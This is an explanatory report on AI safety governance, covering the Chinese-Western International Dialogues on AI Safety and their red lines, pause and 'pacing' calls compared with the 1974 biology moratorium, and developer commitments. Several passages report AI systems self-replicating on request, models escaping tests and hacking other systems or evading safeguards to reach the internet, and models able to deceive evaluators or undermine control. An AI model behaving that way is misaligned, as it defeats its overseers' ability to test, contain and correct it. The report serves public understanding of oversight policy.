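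Sunak's account of the summit supports a different worry about the companies. If it is accurate, three chief executives did more to put AI safety on the British agenda in one private meeting than hundreds of scientists did in public.

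## What have Chinese and Western scientists agreed in the International Dialogues on AI Safety?

The day before Rishi Sunak's summit opened at Bletchley Park, nineteen scientists and policy experts published a statement that asked for far more than the sentence he had quoted. They had met earlier that October at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the meeting with two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing: Andrew Yao, who like Bengio has won the Turing Award, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. The group has since met in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the meetings, began inside the research nonprofit FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme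 AI risks*.

### Why Pugwash?

Participants in an unofficial dialogue speak only for themselves, so a professor can suggest a concession, hear the objections and drop it. A diplomat who made the same suggestion would have more or less offered the concession. Participants then take the ideas they haven't dropped to officials at home. The Dialogues include time for this kind of exchange. In Beijing and Venice, the scientists spent the second day presenting their text to officials or other policy figures. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in a separate unofficial dialogue on AI and national security.

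The best-known precedent is the Pugwash conferences. In 1955 Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell appealed to scientists from East and West to meet about the danger of nuclear weapons, and about thirty met in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels credits the conferences with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. He co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which helped host the Venice meeting, so he had a reason to pick a flattering precedent. But the scientists drew the same lesson in their Beijing statement.

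The comparison with Pugwash works because two rival powers again face a danger that neither can remove alone. It is weaker on who must be persuaded, because governments owned the bombs, whereas companies own most of the leading AI systems. The test ban treaty of 1963 came six years after the first Pugwash conference, so three years of Dialogues without a treaty do little to show that they have failed.

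### Oxford, October 2023

CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, published the first statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories believed AI might threaten humanity's existence "in the coming decades". They wanted governments to register every model above a certain capability level, monitor large data centres, and make developers submit to independent audits. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

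The scientists' most drastic proposal concerned red lines, meaning behaviour or uses of AI that nobody should ever allow. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. Developers would have to convince a regulator, both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross a red line. Russell said that developers who could not do so "cannot build or deploy their systems."

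The signatories did not say what the red lines were. They wanted registration to cover open-source copies but did not explain how anyone could shut down every copy of a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

### The five red lines of Beijing

The second meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It contains five red lines, which the signatories called a "non-exhaustive list". Geoffrey Hinton signed this time, as did the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, co-hosted the meeting.

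| Red line | No AI system should … | Can anyone test a model for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | Copying, yes; improvement, only in part |
| Power seeking | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | Not until someone defines "unduly" |
| Assisting weapon development | "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the conventions against biological and chemical weapons | In part, by comparing people who have the model's help with people who don't |
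| Cyberattacks | be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | Largely, on simulated networks |
| Deception | be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other lines | A test can catch a deceptive model but cannot clear an honest one |

The red lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception prohibit models from having these abilities, so a single success in a laboratory shows that a model has crossed one. A failed test is weaker evidence, because a more skilful tester might have got a different result.

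Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran such a test for copying. According to the technology site BGR, they told two models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to clone themselves. The Meta model produced a separate working copy in 50 per cent of trials and the Alibaba model in 90 per cent. The paper's title says that AI systems have "surpassed the self-replicating red line". The models clearly had the practical skill to copy themselves, but the title's claim is debatable because the researchers requested the copies and supplied the computers, which looks a lot like human approval and assistance.

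Self-improvement is harder to test because it happens gradually and takes a lot of computing power. The signatories' red line also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, but a company whose models design their successors does not cross it if its staff approve and help with each step.

To test whether a model helps people develop weapons, researchers can set two groups the same laboratory problem, give only one group the model, and compare the results. A responsible study would stop before anyone made a weapon, so the researchers have to judge from early steps whether the help was "substantial". The clause on the two conventions is hard to apply to a model because the conventions bind states.

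The red line on power-seeking is the vaguest. If a model working on a long task requests more computing time, it has sought more resources, but most users would not mind. A tester can count such requests, but there is no agreed point at which they become undue.

A model good enough at deceiving its examiners would pass every test, including the one for deception. The signatories tried to deal with this by putting the burden of proof on developers, who would have to rule out a breach through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. They also wanted countries to allow AI products only from places whose rules had passed an international audit. The threat of losing markets would then enforce the safety rules, as the threat of losing grants did for the NIH's rules.

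### Venice and the machinery

By the third meeting, from 5 to 8 September 2024, the participants were mostly discussing institutions. The chair of a European committee on AI standards and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined them. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over capabilities, and made three proposals.

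They called the first "Emergency Preparedness Agreements and Institutions". Each country would have an authority that registers advanced models and collects reports of accidents and misuse. An international body would bring these authorities together to agree on contingency plans and on tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger a prearranged response. If a model in one country began breaking into computers abroad, officials would already know who had built it and whom to call in other countries.

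The second was a "Safety Assurance Framework", which resembles the biologists' idea of matching containment to risk. It would work in stages:

1. Experts set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to a red line.
2. A model below the thresholds needs only limited testing.
3. For a model above them, the developer writes a safety case, an argument with numbers that would convince other scientists that the design is safe. Outside auditors check it, with access to the company's staff, systems and records.
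4. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or releases it.
5. After release, automated checks confirm that the assumptions in the safety case still hold, and shut the model down if someone uses it outside the conditions it was designed for.

In a safety case, a developer has to explain why nothing will go wrong, as well as test the model. The signatories wanted this explanation because they thought testing gave only a "coarse-grained understanding", even if a company tested a model for a month and found no problems.

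The third proposal was for independent research on verification, meaning ways for one state to check another's claims about AI without seeing its secrets. The signatories suggested audits, tamper-resistant software records, and mechanisms built into AI chips. These might let a state confirm, without obtaining the model, that a foreign company had declared its largest training runs.

Two versions of the Venice text are in circulation. In the one Gardels printed, the research funds are eventually meant to reach a third of AI research and development spending, in line with the demand made in Oxford and Beijing. The one in AGORA's archive has only "a significant fraction", which makes it hard to establish that a developer has fallen short.

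### Shanghai and deception

Until their fourth meeting, from 22 to 25 July 2025, the participants had described loss of control mostly as a future danger. At that meeting, they wrote that some AI systems already showed a "capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' efforts at safety and control. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* states that the participants supported this claim with examples and case studies. Capability and propensity differ because a model might be able to mislead its developer but never do so.

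This was a problem for the framework they had proposed in Venice, because a safety case depends partly on how a model behaves when people examine it. If the model behaves differently under examination, that evidence is unreliable. The signatories asked for monitoring before and after release, and for red lines that outsiders could verify. They also wanted more research into systems that are "safe by design", so that safety would depend less on catching bad behaviour afterwards.

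Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, judged in its *Special Edition* (2025) that much of the text repeated earlier statements and that the main new element was its sense of urgency. Concordia's assessment was not independent, because its chief executive had signed the statement.

### London and cyberattacks

The fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, was about the misuse of AI. According to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the participants predicted that within a year, people with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities that only states had possessed. This forecast can be checked in April 2027, and none of the earlier statements contains one as easy to check.

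Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the full text in English and Chinese in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger tests and a delayed release. During the delay, trusted defenders would use the model to find and repair weaknesses. The signatories asked for a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination. For biology, they proposed graded oversight modelled on biosafety levels, similar to the P1 to P4 laboratory levels of 1976.

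In Beijing, the participants wrote that no system should be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself. Two years later, in London, they reported that some systems could already perform attacks that had once taken specialists weeks, and could find flaws in every major operating system and browser. The Oxford proposal required shutting down any system that crossed a red line, but the London text does not use the term "red line" and asks for identity checks and delays instead. The scientists may have thought that no system had quite crossed the line, since many attacks still involve a human. Or they may have concluded that no one would shut down a commercial product because of what it could do.

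### How close are the signatories to power?

Yao heads Tsinghua's College of AI, and Fortune (2024) called him the mentor of some of China's most successful technology entrepreneurs. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, he and Hinton met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, the group of 24 officials at the top of the Communist Party. Xue Lan directs Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance and chaired the expert committee that wrote China's 2019 AI governance principles. Fu Ying, who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, is a former vice foreign minister. Zhang's background is more in industry.

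These people advise officials but do not make policy. Two less famous signatories of the Shanghai statement, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work closer to government, at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. This state-affiliated think tank helps set Chinese AI standards and manages the safety commitments Chinese companies have signed.

The Western signatories have weaker links to the US government than the Chinese signatories have to theirs. None of the Western signatories listed a current federal post. Bengio, a Canadian, chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, and the head of Singapore's AI safety institute signed the Beijing and Venice statements.

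Few signatories come from frontier AI developers. In the first four lists of signatories, the only employee of a leading Western developer is Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, who signed in Venice and Shanghai. Dan Hendrycks signed in Shanghai while advising Elon Musk's company xAI. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta signed, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the 2023 extinction statement. The signatories from Chinese companies were more senior. Besides the two who signed in Beijing, Zhipu's chief scientist signed in Venice and a co-founder of the start-up StepFun signed in Shanghai, but nobody signed from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

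Gardels hoped that "disinterested scientists" could restrain the companies. The Chinese signatories do not quite fit that description, which is probably an advantage, because any company founder among them can change what their company does.

### Did the texts reach policy?

After the Venice meeting, Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a "credible source of references" for policies and regulations. He named no policy, and the claim appears in the organisers' own announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is a more independent source. Its *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) states that unofficial talks, with the Oxford and Beijing statements as examples, have "informed" later official negotiations, which could mean anything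 from copied clauses to a passing mention.

Some Chinese texts do resemble the statements. The World AI Conference opened in Shanghai the day after the fourth Dialogue ended, and its organisers released an action plan that included emergency response, shared information about threats, and safety tests that countries would accept from one another. The Venice signatories had asked for much the same ten months earlier. But Concordia notes that the plan came from the conference, with no direct backing from the central government and no named body to carry it out. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the American and Chinese governments proposed in September 2026 to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. This proposal also resembles the Venice plan, though officials could have taken the idea from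 Cold War hotlines.

The clearest technical result of the red lines is a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the fourth Dialogue, published in 2025. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and several other dangers. The laboratory's researchers then tested 18 leading models against them. Concordia, which helped to write the framework, says the framework put into practice an idea that the laboratory's director had presented in July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting. The timing and vocabulary suggest that the Dialogues had some influence, though the laboratory was also following the safety frameworks of Western companies.

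### What is a Chinese signature worth?

A sceptic can doubt how much the Chinese signatures mean. Scholars at state universities are unlikely to sign a text that the authorities oppose, so their signatures may reflect official permission more than personal conviction. China also has a motive to support restraint if American companies are ahead. And the signatories may lack influence at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a government-backed counterpart to Western AI safety institutes, as a "significant victory" for people who had long warned of catastrophe. It also saw a tension between their work and a domestic agenda focused on development.

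If Beijing allows prominent advisers to call for registration, audits and limits on Chinese models, that is some evidence that it is willing to discuss these measures. Chinese experts outside the Dialogues have also raised concerns about self-improving AI. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist, warned in July 2025 that self-improving systems could exceed human control, three months after he briefed the Politburo on AI. In September 2026 China's main standards body for AI wrote of a "self-accelerating trend" that included recursive self-improvement, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). These warnings make it less likely that the signatories were putting on a show for foreigners. They also make it harder to credit the Dialogues with spreading the concern, since Chinese experts may have reached it by themselves.

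The suspicion about motives is harder to dispel because each side suspects the other. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each government sees the other as the problem. A Chinese reader could reasonably doubt that Russell's signature reveals much about the White House's plans.

Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua, replies in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that sincerity is the wrong thing to worry about. Cold War arms control did not depend on trust, since each side could check the other with seismic monitors, satellites and inspectors. Dong thinks tests before release and tamper-evident records of what a model has done could serve the same purpose for AI. But auditors need to be given access, whereas a seismometer can detect an explosion without the other side's cooperation. The Venice signatories wrote only of methods that might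 let states check each other "in the future", and asked for money to develop them.

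## Has any AI statement brought about a halt like the moratorium of 1974?

The biologists' letter of July 1974 stopped two types of experiment for seven months, and no AI statement has had a comparable effect. Four calls since 2023 are similar enough to compare with it. The Future of Life Institute issued two, a letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause and a statement in October 2025 against building superintelligence. In July 2026, employees of competing AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means deliberately slowing AI development across all leading developers at once. That September, Amodei (2026) urged his own company, Anthropic, and its competitors to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the heads of several rival companies endorsed the idea.

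| Call | Who signed | What was to stop | For how long | Who obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists' letter, July 1974 | Eleven scientists, some of whom had done such experiments | Two types of experiment | Until an international meeting | Everyone, as far as anyone knows |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | More than 30,000 people, few of them from leading developers | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | No leading developer |
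| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Scientists, politicians and celebrities | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | No leading developer |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,171 employees of AI companies | Nothing yet | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | One company head, with rivals' endorsements | Nothing outright; capabilities were to grow more slowly | No fixed period | Two companies delayed some training, separately |

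### The six-month pause of 2023

The pause letter appeared on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to one quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. OpenAI had recently written that it might "at some point" be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the signatories replied that this point had come.

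This letter looks more like the one of 1974 than any other AI statement does, because it gave a starting date, a length and a limit. But its limit was harder to apply, because a developer finds out how capable a model is only after training it. A biologist knew before starting an experiment whether it involved DNA from an animal virus. The limit could have been based on the computing power used in training instead, but OpenAI had not disclosed that figure for GPT-4.

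The leading developers did the following in the next six months:

- OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. It went on developing products based on GPT-4.
- Google released a model called PaLM 2 in May and announced that it was already training a successor, Gemini. In December it claimed that the largest version of Gemini beat GPT-4 on most standard tests.
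- Anthropic released Claude 2 in July.
- Meta released Llama 2 in July and let people download it.
- Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July.

Google's training of Gemini is the clearest case of a company going against the signatories' request. The models released that summer were probably no more powerful than GPT-4, so releasing them did not conflict with the letter. OpenAI may even have complied for a while, but Altman did not present this as a response to the letter. He complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

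Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in September 2023 that company leaders had told him privately they wanted to pause but could not do it alone. If so, a letter from outsiders could not solve their problem, because it did not assure any company that the others would pause too. Boyer and Cohen, by contrast, promised to hold back their own work when they signed the 1974 letter.

Amodei now thinks that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to pausing for research, but the signatories also wanted time for shared rules and outside checks. Amodei asked for both in 2026, and neither required a stronger model to study.

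### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the institute's signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such systems safely and keep them under control, and until the public strongly supported building them.

This was politically the broadest of the four groups. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed alongside former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, former Obama adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. No head of a frontier AI developer signed. Several had signed the sentence on extinction in 2023, but signing this statement would have meant renouncing a goal their companies had announced. Meta already had a division called Superintelligence Labs, and Microsoft set up a superintelligence team two weeks after the statement.

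A prohibition like this also gives a developer little idea which project to cancel. Each new model may be better than the last without being superintelligent, so a company could keep training larger models for years and deny at every stage that the ban applied. No one could prove a breach until the system already existed. The biologists avoided this problem by banning the experiments they feared instead of the organism that might result.

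### Asking for an option

The employees' statement of July 2026 had the right signatories for a moratorium but did not call for one. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the statement appeared on 28 July with 1,134 names and that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. OpenAI had recently disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems.

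The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They said society might need "the option to buy time", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development.

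Peter Wildeford, head of policy at an advocacy group, had talked to many of the AI workers. "They don't want a pause," he said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party confirming that everyone else was too. The statement did not specify the tools, when they should be ready, or what would justify using them.

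Some of the personal comments published with the statement went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race" in which no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved. The biologists had announced their own halt without waiting for the government, but they mainly risked losing credit for discoveries, whereas a company that stops alone could lose customers and investors.

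### Amodei's three steps

People in the companies grew more pessimistic in early September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

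Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He gave two reasons for his change of mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months a misbehaving group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier AI developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. The evaluators check how the company trains its models as well as the finished products, and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.
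2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei described several levels of ambition for international agreements. The most feasible was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on systems that improve themselves would be hardest.

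Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hoped to gain perhaps an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability, but he set no date and did not specify how much slower progress should be. A company could therefore agree with the essay without knowing whether its present plans were too fast.

### Where the endorsers differed

Altman called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised OpenAI would have them too. Musk also said development had to slow down. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, counted Google's leaders among the supporters of a coordinated slowdown. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks but thought it would be worth it. OpenAI also said it would not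 go public that year while it continued its safety work.

His endorsement had limits. Like Amodei, he said that pacing did not mean an end to innovation, Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI had also been trying to weaken or defeat proposals in several American states for compulsory outside audits, according to Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios. A company can consistently welcome auditors it has invited and oppose those it cannot dismiss, but only auditors it cannot dismiss could enforce a halt.

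Amodei and Altman disagreed more openly about the law. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, so a pact to delay new models might be illegal even if its purpose was safety. Amodei therefore thought some forms of coordination would need government support. Altman welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting.

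Both positions are sound because they concern different actions. A company can hire evaluators or postpone its own training without asking anyone. In a coordinated slowdown, it promises a rival that it will postpone training if the rival does the same, and that promise carries a legal risk. Biologists in 1974 could make such promises in a journal because universities were not selling competing products.

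By the autumn the companies also disagreed about what to limit. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman had described to employees three proposals under discussion in the industry, and said the developers were unlikely to agree easily on one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which would rise as safety methods improved. Amodei, in a second essay the same day, wanted to limit the speed of development.

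A cap would let a company advance as fast as it liked until it reached the permitted level, where it would have to wait, while a speed limit would slow it down now but might eventually let it build a system of any ability. A company far ahead of its rivals would reach the cap first, which gives the rivals a reason to prefer a cap.

### The replies from Washington

Donald Trump rejected the idea within two days. He told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. He considered the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen, as MPR News reported in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He answered demands for guardrails by saying that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation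 despite warnings from tech leaders*.

Some of Trump's allies thought the companies were acting in their own interest. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to obtain regulations in its own favour. The suspicion is reasonable, as it was with the executives' signatures in 2023, but it does not fit the later delays in training well, because those gave competitors time to catch up.

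The administration's main argument against a pause concerned China. Shortly before Amodei's essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter.

Amodei shared part of this worry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he gave the danger of authoritarian states building AI first as a reason not to stop. He thought the United States could slow from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" without losing much of its advantage, especially if it kept restricting exports of advanced chips to China. By his own estimate, American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A delay of six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, while a delay of one or two years would use up all of it unless China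 slowed down as well. His argument therefore supports short delays, but the extra year or two he hoped for depends on his third step.

The biologists could not check on closed countries such as the Soviet Union either. But their moratorium could hold among scientists who published their work, and few Western politicians in 1974 saw gene splicing as a race they had to win.

The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September did not slow anyone down. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei welcomed the accord because it recommended steps similar to his evaluators.

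### What the companies delayed

OpenAI and Anthropic did postpone some pretraining and reinforcement learning work in 2026. In pretraining, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, comes later.

| Company and date | Work delayed | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | To secure its research systems and extend monitoring |
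| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most powerful models | Unclear | An internal model had got round safeguards and reached the internet |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | To improve security and alignment |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first of these delays. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, although smaller ones continued. The company reported that the new monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. OpenAI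 also slowed work on its Astra model in August because of the model's hacking ability, but released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

Anthropic announced its summer pause about two weeks after OpenAI announced its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted Anthropic's November delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard before it trained the next generation (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A Chinese business news report, Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), adds that the delay will continue if the company misses its safety targets in January. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

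These costs are real, but it is doubtful that they slowed AI much. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at prediction after pretraining. They scored 127 and 149 on a scale of overall capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A company that postpones pretraining can keep improving its existing models. It can also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance faster when it resumes. Anthropic has acknowledged both problems.

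The general pace of AI development also suggests that there has been no comparable halt. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. If this is right and the later delay stopped all progress at the company for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed.

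### Did the calls cause the delays?

Some people in the industry credited the employees' statement with the summer pauses. A commentator known as Roon, who is widely believed to work at OpenAI, asked, "Pacing the frontier success story?" The timing is consistent with this, and OpenAI adopted the statement's vocabulary when it announced that it was "pacing model development".

The companies' own explanations suggest a cause other than the statement. OpenAI began suspending work immediately after the July incident, which also alarmed the people who signed the statement. Its safety framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, had already committed it to pausing development of a model as good at hacking as Astra appeared to be. The statement may have made the pauses easier to announce and to present as responsible instead of embarrassing, but both companies would probably have stopped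 to repair their systems without it.

Anthropic's November delay is better evidence, because there was no emergency to explain it and Amodei had argued for slowing down in a public essay two months earlier. But Amodei also runs Anthropic, and he may have postponed the training because he already believed the essay's argument. A rival delaying its training because he had asked would be evidence that he influenced someone else. OpenAI did pause in September, but that followed another security failure.

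The companies did not act together either. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared August 2026 to a motor race under a yellow flag, when nobody may overtake, but noted that the AI developers had no formal agreement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. When one company pauses, others can even speed up if they see a chance to overtake it.

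Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that Anthropic's example can substitute for an agreement. Amodei's theory is that a leading company with good safety practices prompts its rivals to adopt the same standard, a "race to the top". Mowshowitz replies that such a company also draws them towards superintelligence, and that its standard is far too low for building it. Amodei concedes the first point, accepting that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

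### Which call comes closest to 1974?

The 2023 pause letter is closest to the 1974 letter in wording, because it is the only AI statement that asked developers to stop a described kind of work for a stated time. But the 1974 letter is remembered because laboratories obeyed it, and Amodei's essay comes closest to achieving that. Amodei and at least one endorser of the essay controlled laboratories that did the work in question, and both laboratories postponed some of it within weeks or months.

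The resemblance is still distant. The biologists all put off the same experiments, and they ended the moratorium together at Asilomar. OpenAI and Anthropic put off different stages of training at different times, and each decides for itself when to resume. Amodei also continues to call a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible.

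One of his smaller measures comes closer to the precision of the 1974 letter. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. An engineer there can tell whether the rule applies to a planned experiment and on what day the wait ends. The wait is short, and the rule is a voluntary trial at a single company, but other developers could copy it and an embedded evaluator could check it.

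## Have AI developers changed their conduct?

AI developers now test new models for dangerous abilities, publish rules for responding to the results, and occasionally hold a model back, all of which were rare before 2023. Scientists' statements seem to have contributed little directly to these changes. Governments requested most of the specific promises developers made, and nobody outside the companies could enforce them. Developers usually explain particular decisions by citing their own test results or their competitors.

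### From statements to promises

In July 2023, less than two months after the statement on extinction risk, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The seven included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The companies promised to:

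- attack their own models to find dangerous abilities, and have outsiders do the same ("red-teaming")
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect their models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- research the risks to society
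- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer

The July text covered only models more powerful than any available at the time, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* A company could therefore release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

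The extinction statement had asked for none of these measures. It may have made the White House's request easier to justify, but the instructions came from the government. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, still describes them that way, listing the White House commitments among the existing building blocks for national rules.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies first signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more demanding. Each signatory agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to explain what it would do if a model reached one. It promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not reduce the risks enough, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Signatories also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris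 in February 2025.

This resembles what scientists at the first International Dialogue had proposed in Oxford seven months earlier, except that the scientists wanted developers to have to convince a regulator, while the Seoul signatories could judge for themselves.

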